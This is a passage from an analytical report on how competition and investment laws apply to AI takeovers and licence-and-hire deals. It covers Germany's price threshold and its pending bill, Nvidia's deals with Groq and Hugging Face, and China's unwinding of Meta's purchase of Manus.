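
The competition lawyer Alan Riley had warned of this after the Illumina judgment, according to Wolters Kluwer's post. He expected cautious companies to notify several national authorities and the Commission voluntarily, at considerable expense to everyone. As a remedy, he proposed a joint notice on how Article 22 should apply to takeovers of innovative start-ups. The 2026 statement covers only national powers, so companies still have no common guidance on when a call-in will lead to a review in Brussels.

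## Germany's threshold based on the price of a deal, and the bill to extend it

Germany has no call-in power. Since June 2017 it has instead required companies to notify some takeovers based on their price, even if the company being bought has hardly any sales. That gives buyers a figure to check before they sign, which Nvidia complains it lacks in Italy. But the target must also have substantial activity in Germany, and the Federal Cartel Office, the companies and the courts have disagreed about what that means.

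### Why the law counts the price

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had about 450 million users, but its revenue the year before was only about $10 million, so the purchase met neither the EU's turnover thresholds nor Germany's. The European Commission could review the deal, which it cleared, only because three other member states had jurisdiction and the companies asked the Commission to take the case instead.

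The case helped persuade German lawmakers that turnover alone was a poor guide to a deal's importance. A buyer that pays hundreds of millions for a company with almost no sales expects something from it that last year's accounts don't show. The federal government (Bundesregierung) still reasons this way in its bill to amend the competition act, the *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026). It writes in the explanatory text that a price above €400 million for a company with low sales may be a strong sign that a market is about to change.

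A threshold based on price alone, however, would let Germany review expensive takeovers anywhere in the world, because a high price does not mean that the target does business in Germany. The law therefore also requires substantial activity in Germany, which limits review to deals with a link to the country.

### What counts towards the €400 million

The value of a deal is everything of monetary value that the seller receives from the buyer in connection with the merger, plus any debts that the buyer takes over. This includes cash, shares in the buyer, licence payments to the seller and money for the seller's promise not to compete. It also includes earn-outs, which are later payments that depend on the business reaching agreed targets. The companies must give the office the total and explain how they calculated it.

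Earn-outs make the calculation a matter of judgement. Suppose a buyer pays €300 million at closing, takes over €20 million of debt and promises another €150 million if the start-up's model reaches a certain revenue. If the companies expect the whole earn-out to be paid, the deal is worth €470 million. If they value the earn-out at half of the €150 million, the deal is worth €395 million and they don't have to notify it. The office can question the estimate only if it learns of the deal.

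Licence payments count towards the price, which is why Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with Inflection met the price threshold. It is less clear whether payments to employees count, because the definition covers what the seller receives and a signing bonus goes to an engineer. A buyer that spent €300 million on a licence and €200 million on staff bonuses could argue that it had stayed below the threshold, although it had paid €500 million for the team and technology.

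### Measuring activity when nobody pays

Joint guidance from the German and Austrian competition authorities, last revised in 2022, recommends measures that are standard in the industry and hard to manipulate. For a free digital service, these are normally user numbers, such as monthly active users or unique visitors. The amount and importance of the data Germans share with the service can also count.

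The office can treat product development in Germany as substantial activity if the work is close enough to the market, even if the company has no users and has not yet dealt with future customers. An AI laboratory in Munich with no product could therefore fall under German merger control, while a laboratory in San Francisco doing the same work would not, unless Germans already used what it made.

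Neither the law nor the guidance sets a minimum number of users, and the office's announcement on Inflection did not supply one.

### The threshold's record

By early 2025 the office had recorded about 130 cases under the threshold, or roughly 17 a year. The number seems to have grown, since the government now estimates that about 30 filings a year, a small fraction of the German total, depend on this threshold alone.

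The effect of the filings is harder to show. The government writes that the threshold has broadly proved itself, but it names no harmful merger that the office stopped because of it. The three deals it names are Microsoft's with OpenAI and Inflection, which the office could not review, and Meta's purchase of the software company Kustomer, which the office cleared. A threshold can also deter deals that companies expect the office to block, and those deals do not appear in the statistics. Still, on the public evidence, the case for the German rule rests more on the deals it could catch than on those it has caught.

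### Meta, Kustomer and the meaning of "substantial"

In November 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to buy Kustomer for a reported $1 billion. Kustomer, a US company, sold software that businesses used to manage contact with their customers. According to Clifford Chance's *German Federal Court of Justice Broadens "Substantial Operations in Germany" Test*, Kustomer had only a handful of German business clients and modest German revenue, but its software processed large volumes of data about German consumers who were customers of its clients.

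The Federal Cartel Office decided that Kustomer's activity in Germany was substantial and required Meta to file its purchase of the company for review. Meta filed under protest, and the office cleared the purchase in early 2022. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf later sided with Meta, finding Kustomer's German presence negligible because most of its direct customers were abroad.

On 17 June 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in its first decision on the threshold. It held that processing the data of German end users is part of a company's activity in Germany, even if the contracts are mainly with foreign businesses. The court looked to the possible effect on competition in Germany, where Meta might have used the data to improve its advertising. It also held that activity is "substantial" unless it is marginal, and that turnover isn't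 decisive.

This could matter a great deal for AI companies, because many start-ups sell access to their models to other businesses, which build them into their own products. If an American travel site uses such a model to answer questions from German holidaymakers, the model's developer is in much the same position as Kustomer. It may have substantial activity in Germany without knowing how many of its end users are German.

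The ruling left several points open. Kustomer had a few German clients, so the court did not need to decide whether data about Germans would be enough if all of a company's clients were foreign. Clifford Chance thinks the reasoning suggests it would. The government also considers it unresolved whether future activity counts and where activity ends and mere effects begin. The court gave no figure for what is marginal. It ruled seven months after the office closed the Inflection case, and without Pi's German user numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the lower bar would have changed the outcome of that case.

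### What the bill would change

The economics ministry published a first draft on 4 June 2026, and the government adopted its own version in mid-July. The bill would raise the turnover thresholds, leave the price where it is, and extend the activity test to the future:

| Condition | Current law | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all parties together | Over €500m | Over €750m |
| German turnover of one party | Over €50m | Over €75m |
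| And either: German turnover of another party | Over €17.5m | Over €20m |
| Or: price of the deal | Over €400m | Over €400m |
| With the target's activity in Germany | Substantial now | Substantial now, or expected to become so |

The large technology companies easily exceed both the old figures and the higher ones, so the increases in the bill make no difference to them as buyers. The last row is the one that matters for AI deals.

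The government's main reason is that a digital business can have great disruptive potential in Germany even before it launches there. It cites the two Microsoft deals as examples, and notes that some such deals are reviewed by no authority in the world despite their economic importance.

The idea of covering future activity is older than the Microsoft cases. According to Noerr, the original draft of the 2017 reform included it, but lawmakers later dropped it. In 2022 the Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the government on competition, proposed removing the activity requirement or at least extending it to expected activity. The government chose the second option.

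The word "expected" carries a lot of weight in the new rule, and the bill itself doesn't define it. The explanatory text gives these guidelines:

- A reliable forecast will in most cases reach no further than two years ahead. It can be longer if there is clear evidence, for example in an industry with slow innovation cycles, but three to five years should normally be the upper limit.
- A market entry that is merely conceivable does not count, and the effect in Germany must be more than marginal.
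- The further a product is from the market at the time of the deal, the less foreseeable its effects in Germany are.
- Experience with similar products can support a forecast. The government's typical case is digital technology developed abroad but clearly aimed at users worldwide.

The last guideline would cover most AI start-ups with a product. Nearly every chatbot, coding assistant or image generator is aimed at users worldwide, and companies usually offer them in Germany at launch or soon after. The forecast is therefore easy for these companies, and a buyer of the usual size would mainly have to check the price. But nobody could reliably predict what sales or users a research laboratory with no plans for a product would have in two years. Such a laboratory may be worth billions, so the extended test would still miss some of the most expensive deals in AI.

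The government's examples show another limit. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, a two-year forecast would have ended in July 2021, 16 months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI did begin selling access to its models in 2020, and the office might have relied on those sales if it had foreseen them. For Inflection, the office would have had to judge whether Pi's German audience was likely to grow much while the company was turning to business customers. It might have had a better argument based on what Inflection's team would build at Microsoft, since supplies that are likely after the merger also count under the explanatory text.

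The government also expects the wider test to let Germany refer more deals to the Commission. National law would require companies to notify these deals, so Nvidia's objection to discretionary call-ins would not apply directly to the referrals. A company could still complain that it could not have predicted the forecast.

### A two-week notice instead of a full filing

To limit the burden, the bill would create a short notice for deals that are subject to review only because of their price. The companies would state who they are, what they earn, where their present or expected activities overlap or depend on each other, and why they want the deal. If the office did not ask for a full filing within two weeks, the companies could go ahead. The office would have to ask for one unless an in-depth review was obviously unnecessary, and it would not have to give reasons.

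The government estimates that a full filing takes a company 60 hours of work and €15,000 in legal fees, compared with 20 hours and €5,000 for a notice. It expects about 32 such deals a year, two more than now, and thinks the office would demand a full filing in only about two of them.

The notice may be less brief than it sounds, because companies can explain their reasons by submitting papers prepared for the decision to buy, such as board presentations, minutes and valuations. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects these documents to become important early in a German review for the first time (*Twelfth Draft Amendment to the German Merger Control Thresholds*, 2026). That would make the notice more useful to the office, since a board paper explaining why a start-up without revenue is worth a billion euros is probably better evidence of the start-up's importance than any user statistic.

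### Who objects, and to what

The strongest criticism of the forecast comes from the German start-up association, the Startup-Verband. Its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a response to the June draft, calls the test too vague for founders and investors to know whether a sale would need review. The two-year horizon and the possible evidence appear only in the explanatory text, which does not bind the office. The association predicts that buyers will avoid German start-ups when in doubt, or arrange deals so that no link to Germany is visible. Because investors fund young companies in the hope of selling them later, it argues that obstacles to sales would also make it harder for start-ups to raise money.

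It would prefer to drop the extension. Failing that, it wants the law itself to set a clear time limit and verifiable criteria, and it wants the price threshold to rise with company valuations, because the threshold has been €400 million since 2017. It counts eleven takeovers of German start-ups above that price since 2022, none by a designated gatekeeper.

The point about vagueness is a good one, and the government could easily adopt the remedy. The fear for German start-ups is less convincing. A German start-up worth more than €400 million will usually have substantial activity in the country already, so its sale has required a filing since 2017, and the government knows of no sale that this has prevented. The extension mainly affects foreign companies that have yet to enter the German market. The absence of gatekeepers among the buyers doesn't prove much either, because Nvidia isn't a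 gatekeeper.

Business groups broadly share the complaint. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) expects the wider test to create new uncertainty and considers the increase in the turnover thresholds too small, according to its *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*. The digital association Bitkom also wants clearer wording, according to an entry in parliament's lobbying register, the Lobbyregister (2026).

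The Federal Cartel Office takes nearly the opposite position. Heuking's *Overview of the Draft Bill for the 12th GWB Amendment* (2026), a law firm's summary of the office's statement of 19 June, reports that the office welcomed the extension but thought it did not go far enough. The office wanted to replace the substantial activity test with the general test for whether German competition law applies to conduct abroad, which is whether the conduct has effects in Germany. According to SZA's *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht* (2026), the government kept the old term, though the bill's explanatory text interprets activity largely in terms of effects. The office had more success with its request to make the short notice voluntary, so that companies with an obviously difficult deal can go straight to a full filing.

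The office also opposed the higher turnover thresholds, fearing they would leave gaps in small regional markets. The ministry expected the change to remove about one in-depth review a year, and the office replied that a single harmful merger could cost customers far more than companies would save. The government estimates that all the merger changes together would save businesses €2.8 million a year. A merger that raised prices by 1 percent in a market worth €300 million would cancel out those savings, but not every in-depth review leads to a finding of harm.

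Andreas Mundt, the office's president, has also suggested supplementing the price threshold with a call-in system based on clear thresholds, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The bill does not include a call-in system.

The bill reached the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 14 August 2026. The government marked it as especially urgent because it also contains new reporting rules for petrol prices. In early October the Greens tabled a rival motion for more consumer-friendly competition law, according to *Grüne verlangen verbraucherfreundliches Kartellrecht* (2026) from the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament. Experts advising the Bundestag on 14 October were divided on the reform (Jeglinski, 2026, *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*), and the bill had not become law by then. It would take effect the day after it is promulgated, but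 the office has until the end of July 2027 to revise its guidance, so companies may have to make their first forecasts without the revised guidance.

### Austria, South Korea and India

Three other countries combine a price with a local test:

| Country | In force since | Price | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | June 2017 | Over €400m | Substantial activity, not defined in figures |
| Austria | November 2017 | Over €200m | Significant activity, not defined in figures |
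| South Korea | December 2021 | At least 600 billion won (roughly $400m) | At least 1 million customers or users in a month during the past three years, or research in the country costing at least 30 billion won a year |
| India | September 2024 | Over 20 billion rupees (a little over $200m) | For digital services, at least 10 percent of worldwide users, turnover or sales handled |

Austria's test is similar to Germany's but has a lower price threshold. In May 2020 Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, for a reported $400 million (about €370 million at the time), which was below the German threshold but well above the Austrian one. Facebook did not notify the purchase in Austria, and an Austrian court fined it €9.6 million. The Austrian courts then cleared the deal subject to conditions, but the UK's CMA later ordered Facebook's parent company to sell Giphy.

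Austria also played a larger part than Germany in the Kustomer case. Meta's purchase met Austria's price threshold, so Austria could refer it to the European Commission under Article 22, and several other countries joined the request. The Commission cleared the purchase in January 2022 after Meta promised to give Kustomer's rivals free access to its messaging channels for ten years. The price threshold of one small country thus led to a remedy for the whole European Economic Area. The German courts spent three more years on whether Germany had jurisdiction.

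South Korea and India use figures instead of an open-ended test of substance. A start-up with a popular free chatbot can usually tell from its own records whether it meets them. Under India's rules, the price also includes payments for technology licences and similar side agreements made within two years of the deal, which makes it harder to split the price between contracts.

India's test uses shares of worldwide totals, so on user numbers alone, a chatbot with 500 million users, 45 million of them in India, falls short, while one with 2,000 users, 200 of them in India, meets the test. South Korea uses the number of people instead, and its research criterion covers a laboratory that has no product. Both countries' tests count only existing users, sales or spending, so they miss a foreign start-up that plans to launch in either country next spring, which is the kind of company the German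 bill is meant to reach.

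## Nvidia and Groq: a $20 billion licence under US law

On 24 December 2025 Nvidia announced that it would license technology from Groq, an American designer of AI chips, and hire the people who ran the company. The reported price was $20 billion, far above the price thresholds in Germany, Austria, South Korea, India and the United States. But US companies have to notify the government only of acquisitions of shares or assets, and on paper Nvidia had acquired neither. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

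### What Nvidia bought and what Groq kept

Groq's chips are for inference, which means running AI models that are already trained. Nvidia has roughly 90 percent of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, according to a letter to Nvidia published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Inference is more competitive than training. Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than GPUs for running language models. That figure is Groq's own, but Nvidia evidently considered the technology valuable.

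The agreement had the same two main parts as Microsoft's with Inflection. Groq granted a non-exclusive licence, so it can still use its designs and license them to others. Nvidia hired Groq's founder and chief executive Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and many other key employees. On 16 March 2026, less than twelve weeks after the announcement, Nvidia presented an inference processor that incorporates Groq's technology.

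The $20 billion figure comes from the press. Nvidia's annual report gives $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia had paid $2.9 billion of that $4 billion by late July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The other $3 billion in the press figure may be shares for the people Nvidia hired, which a company normally books as pay over several years, but Nvidia has not explained the difference.

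Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as developed technology. Under US accounting rules, a company can record goodwill only if it has acquired a business. Goodwill also includes the value of the team, because a workforce cannot be recorded as a separate asset. Nvidia therefore told its shareholders, in effect, that it had bought a business and that about 85 percent of the price was for something other than the licensed technology. Accounting definitions don't bind the Justice Department or a court, but these entries are hard to reconcile with the idea that Nvidia took a licence and did some recruiting.

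Groq's last funding round, in September 2025, valued the company at about $6.9 billion. Three months later, Nvidia paid roughly two and a half times that. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* gives a lower valuation of $3.5 billion, which would make the multiple nearly five.

Groq still exists, owns its designs and runs a cloud service that lets customers use its chips. It has been raising $650 million to rebuild around its remaining staff and business.

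### The duty to notify and the power to sue

US merger law separates the duty to notify a merger from the question of whether the merger is legal. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers notification. Companies must usually wait 30 days before closing, but if the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission wants to know more, it can send a second request, a demand for documents and data that extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have complied. The act doesn't make any merger illegal.

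Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits a company from acquiring the shares or any part of the assets of another if the acquisition may substantially lessen competition. It sets no deadline for challenging a deal, so antitrust agencies can ask a court to undo one that closed years ago, even if nobody had to report it.

The filing duty depends on the form of the deal. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated an exclusive patent licence as an acquisition of an asset, because the owner gives up even its own right to use the invention. An owner that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps that right and can sell the same licence to others, so the commission does not treat it as an acquisition. Employees are not assets either, since nobody owns them and each one can turn down the offer. Nvidia's $17 billion was more than thirty times the 2025 threshold above which the size of the companies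 no longer mattered, but the price is irrelevant if the deal involves nothing that the act counts as an acquisition.

The commission can change which licences must be filed. In 2013 it extended the filing duty to some drug licences in which the patent owner keeps limited rights, such as the right to manufacture. But that rule covers only exclusive licences, and the commission has made no similar rule for AI or chips.

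Nvidia could still have broken the filing rules. Under a federal regulation, the agencies must disregard any device used to avoid the duty to file and look at the substance of the deal instead. The government would have to prove that Nvidia chose a licence to avoid a filing and that the real transaction required one. Internal emails could settle the question of purpose. On substance, the government could point to the goodwill and to the near-simultaneous departure of Groq's leaders, while Nvidia could point out that Groq is still in business.

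Even if a buyer clearly violated the filing requirement, a full year of fines at $53,088 a day would total about $19 million, or roughly a tenth of 1 percent of what Nvidia paid. A buyer in a hurry could regard that as a modest fee for closing early. Section 7 itself provides for no fines.

### A gap in notice, not in jurisdiction

Section 7 covers the acquisition of part of a company's assets, even if control of the company doesn't change hands. The Next Web argues that a case against Nvidia would be difficult because antitrust law generally depends on a change of control, which a non-exclusive licence doesn't bring about, but this describes EU merger law rather than Section 7. Courts have also read "assets" in Section 7 more broadly than the filing rules do. In 1960 a federal court in New York held that a licence to distribute films on television could be an acquisition of assets. That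 licence was exclusive, however, and the agencies have not yet tested in court whether a non-exclusive licence combined with hiring a team also qualifies.

If a court said no, the agencies could fall back on the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits unlawfully acquiring or maintaining a monopoly, as well as agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Neither prohibition requires a merger. Groq and Nvidia are both Californian companies with American customers, so their deal clearly has the territorial connection that the Inflection case lacked in Germany.

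The gap in American law in the Groq case was therefore notice. Filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot be certain that Nvidia didn't make one, but the Justice Department would have had little reason to ask about avoidance if it had. The department could learn of the $20 billion deal without a filing, because Nvidia announced it on Christmas Eve. But a filing would have given it Nvidia's own documents on the reasons for the deal and, more importantly, time to investigate before Nvidia could hire Ross and his colleagues from Groq. The lack of a filing would matter more for an unannounced $200 million licence, because the agencies might never hear of it.

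### From a television interview to a formal investigation

On 16 January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said on Bloomberg that the agency would look into hiring deals by large technology companies. On 4 February Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Ferguson and the Justice Department, urging the agencies to block or reverse such deals where they broke the law and citing the regulation against avoidance. Warren's office published the letter.

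On 19 March Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and gave him until 3 April to answer. They asked why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq, what share of Groq's workforce Nvidia had hired or would hire, and whether Groq would go on licensing its designs to third parties. The answers would show the purpose and substance of the deal, which are central to the avoidance rule. But a letter from two minority-party senators doesn't oblige a company to provide any information.

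The Justice Department, which can compel answers, opened an investigation shortly after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a *New York Times* story that Reuters summarised on 9 September in *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to unwind the transaction. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

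It became public in late October that officials were also asking whether Nvidia had unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Teleborsa's *Nvidia, rumours* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. This question concerns Nvidia's conduct after the deal. If Nvidia used the scarcity of its GPUs to sell Groq-based processors, the government could act under the Sherman Act without having to prove that the licence was a merger. The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia's business practices, which began under President Biden and also covers its purchases of Run:ai and of SchedMD, a maker of open-source scheduling software for supercomputers, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

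No charge or lawsuit over Groq had followed by the end of October, ten months after Nvidia announced the deal.

### Other licence-and-hire deals

Other deals quickly followed Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection, which European authorities treated as a merger. The two Senate letters list most of them. The companies did not publish prices for the Adept and Character.AI deals, so the figures below for those two come from press reports.

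| Buyer, start-up and date | Price | Form | US inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Licence; Amazon hired the co-founders | Informal inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, July 2024 |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Licence; Google hired the co-founders | Justice Department, reported in May 2025 |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Over $14 billion | 49 percent stake; Meta hired the chief executive | None reported |
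| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence; Google hired two co-founders and research staff | None reported |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Over $900 million | Licence; Nvidia hired the chief executive | None reported for this deal |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17–20 billion | Non-exclusive licence; Nvidia hired the chief executive, the president and others | Justice Department, reported in September 2026 |

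The Next Web reports that Nvidia has since used a similar structure with Poolside, an AI developer, paying $6 billion to license Poolside's "model factory" and hiring 109 people.

The Scale AI deal differed from the others because Meta bought shares. These reportedly carried no votes, however, and the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act counts only voting shares. A company can therefore buy almost half of another for more than $14 billion without having to file, although Section 7 covers shares of every kind.

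Only half of the deals in the table led to a reported inquiry of their own, and none of those inquiries has produced a public case. The agencies may have looked at the rest and found nothing, which they rarely announce. But by the end of 2025 companies could reasonably have concluded that the structure was safe, and the prices they were willing to pay in such deals had risen from hundreds of millions to many billions of dollars.

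### Hugging Face, bought in the ordinary way

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data. Nvidia will pay about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion in shares to retain staff, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the platform has 18 million individual users and 200,000 business customers. It hosts more than 3 million models, and its last funding round, in 2023, valued it at $4.5 billion.

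Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is cheaper than the Groq licence, but Nvidia expects it to take until the first half of 2027 to close because it needs regulatory clearance. The deals probably take different forms because the two companies own different things. Nvidia could get most of what it wanted from Groq by copying designs and hiring engineers. Hugging Face's value lies in its users, its name and the models other people have uploaded, which a licence-and-hire deal would have left behind, just as the chatbot Pi stayed with Inflection. Such deals suit companies whose value lies in their staff and in technology a buyer can copy, which describes many AI laboratories but not all AI companies.

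In the US, buying all of a company's shares at this price requires a filing and a waiting period. The Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. By 29 October, the department had not publicly issued a second request or challenged the deal, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026).

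European authorities have several ways to review the deal. Hugging Face is private and doesn't publish its turnover, but it is unlikely to have the more than €100 million in EU turnover needed to meet even the lower of the EU's own tests, because most people use its platform free of charge. Germany's transaction-value threshold is more likely to apply. The price is far above €400 million, and a site with millions of developers worldwide almost certainly has enough German users to count as substantial activity there. Austria's lower price threshold should apply in the same way. Because the deal would meet their ordinary thresholds, either country could then refer it to the European Commission without the kind of call-in that Nvidia is contesting over Run:ai.

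The deal probably meets the UK's hybrid test as well, given Nvidia's share of the GPU market and the platform's British users. Italy could call in the deal if it found a concrete risk there.

France may have the weakest legal hold over Hugging Face, although it has the closest ties to the company. Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, and about half its staff work in Paris, according to Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026). The French finance ministry can block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and the government counts AI as a critical technology. But the blogger Qiaeru (2026) points out that this power applies to companies incorporated under French law, so it would cover at most the Paris subsidiary, with its offices and employment contracts, while the platform and the brand belong to the American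 parent.

No European authority appears to have announced a review by the end of October. That isn't surprising, because the deal was signed less than two months earlier and companies often spend months discussing a complicated deal with the authorities before formally notifying it.

Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other chipmakers and cloud providers. An authority reviewing a deal can make such a promise a binding condition, as the Commission did when Meta bought Kustomer. No authority had the opportunity to do that before the Groq deal closed.

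### Do these deals reward innovation?

Nvidia argues that the Groq deal rewarded entrepreneurs, promoted innovation and benefited consumers, and each claim has some merit. Investors back start-ups in the hope of a sale, and Groq's investors got several times its last valuation. The press reported at the time that about nine in ten of Groq's employees would move to Nvidia and be paid for their shares. Within months, customers got a new processor from a company that can manufacture and distribute it on a scale Groq could not soon have matched. Other suppliers remain, including AMD and Google, which designs its own chips with Broadcom.

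But an ordinary takeover would have paid the same investors and employees and brought the same chip to market somewhat later. The argument about rewards is a good reason to let start-ups be sold, but it doesn't explain why the sale of Groq should skip the waiting period that applies to the sale of Hugging Face.

Other deals in the table also show that rewards can be uneven when a buyer hires a company's leaders without buying the whole company. Within weeks of Meta's investment, Scale AI dismissed 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors, according to the senators' February letter. Google, which was its largest customer, and other customers left because they saw Scale AI as part of a competitor. Windsurf did better because Cognition, another AI company, bought what remained of it the same month.

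One defence specific to licensing deals is that the technology stays available to others. That is formally true here, whereas in an ordinary takeover Nvidia could have shut competitors out of Groq's designs altogether. The senators reply that a licence loses its value once the engineers who would improve the technology work for Nvidia. They cite OpenAI, which was reportedly considering Groq's chips until the licence ended the talks, and later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. OpenAI may have had other reasons for its choice, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, chip designs become outdated within a few years, and a competitor that licensed Groq's today would have to develop the next generation without the people who made the current one.

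One fair test of Nvidia's claim is whether anyone else takes a licence, and another is whether Groq recovers. If Groq raises its $650 million and sells a new generation of chips to customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, the deal will look much more like a licence.

The companies' best argument is probably speed. Engineers can leave while regulators deliberate, and a start-up waiting ten months for permission to sell itself may also lose customers. The $1 billion that Nvidia set aside to keep Hugging Face's staff gives some idea of how seriously it takes the risk of departures. A review limited to 30 days would carry much less risk, and most deals notified in the US don't need a longer one.

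## Meta and Manus: review based on where a technology came from

On 29 December 2025, the AI start-up Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The buyer was American, and Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore that summer. Four months after the announcement, the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal. It used a national security review of foreign investment, which has no turnover threshold. China's clearest link to the purchase was that Chinese engineers had first developed the product in China.

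### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks, such as market research or coding, with little supervision. The agent divides a task into parts and passes them to language models. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the company to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which dates from April 2022. Engineers there reportedly built an early version of the agent, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte., joined the group around 2023 and later became the agent's official developer.

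Manus released the agent in March 2025, and Chinese state media praised the company as a national success. In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The investment drew attention in Washington because the US had begun to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and laid off employees in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

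Meta did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) put it at more than $2 billion and reported that the companies agreed to the deal in about ten days. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

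### Which competition authorities could have reviewed the purchase

Manus grew too fast for tests based on the previous year's sales. In December 2025 its revenue was running at about $125 million a year, but the EU's turnover tests would have used its 2024 sales, from before its agent existed. The US exemption for purchases of foreign companies at the time allowed up to $126.4 million in American sales and the same amount in American assets, so Manus would probably have qualified even if all its customers had been American.

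Germany and Austria had a better claim to review the deal, because the price was far above their thresholds and Manus sold its agent worldwide, but they would still have needed to find enough local activity. The CMA could probably have used its hybrid test, given Meta's strength in social media and any British customers Manus had. As a gatekeeper, Meta had to report the planned purchase to the European Commission, and Italy could have called in the deal.

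China's competition authority has a call-in power too, and press reports suggested that the government considered using it. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, explains why this was unattractive. A merger review is slow, and the authority would have had to show harm to competition and publish its reasoning. Showing harm in China would have been difficult because Manus had designed the agent for foreign markets and Facebook is blocked in China.

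### Three laws named in January, another used in April

On 8 January 2026 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the ministry would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment, as Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported. He also mentioned cross-border data transfers. The 27 April order came from a different body, the security review office at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. It was based on the rules for foreign investment in China.

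These laws define the connection to China differently:

- **Technology export control** applies when technology on a government list leaves China. The owner's nationality is irrelevant, and so is the company's later address.
- **Outbound investment rules** apply when an investor in China puts money, technology or other assets into a foreign business. The Beijing company might have needed approval, or at least a filing, if it had contributed its technology to the Singapore company.
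- **Foreign investment security review** applies when a foreigner invests in China, "directly or indirectly". In important information technology and certain other sectors, the parties must file before the investment if the foreigner will gain actual control. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, notes that control can include material influence over a company's staff or technology without a majority of the shares.

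Export controls may not have covered Manus's software, even though the case was about technology. Chambers found that the most relevant entry on the government's export control list is narrower than it appears. For speech recognition and AI interfaces, for example, it covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Lawyers disagreed publicly about whether other entries might apply. The government also wanted to reverse the change of ownership, which O'Melveny points out that export and data rules do not allow.

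The security review can last 105 working days or more, and the office can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the office prohibits a deal that the companies have already closed, they must restore the earlier situation. O'Melveny reports that the Manus deal was the first completed deal that China ordered undone under these rules, which date from 2021.

### Why the move to Singapore did not settle the matter

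The research firm Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* identified a legal difficulty in that the rules cover investment within China, but the company Meta bought was in Singapore. The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. It referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not name Meta or any other company. That wording probably allowed the office to treat the Chinese research, the transfer to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one event.

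Commentary in Chinese state-affiliated media supports this reading. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises an article by an account linked to the state broadcaster, in which the lawyer Shen Ziying said the companies should have filed because Meta would gain actual control of important technology. Shen listed risks concerning the algorithms, the research team and the data. The commentary described the move as an attempt to develop technology with Chinese resources and then sell it abroad without Chinese review. Meta maintains that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law".

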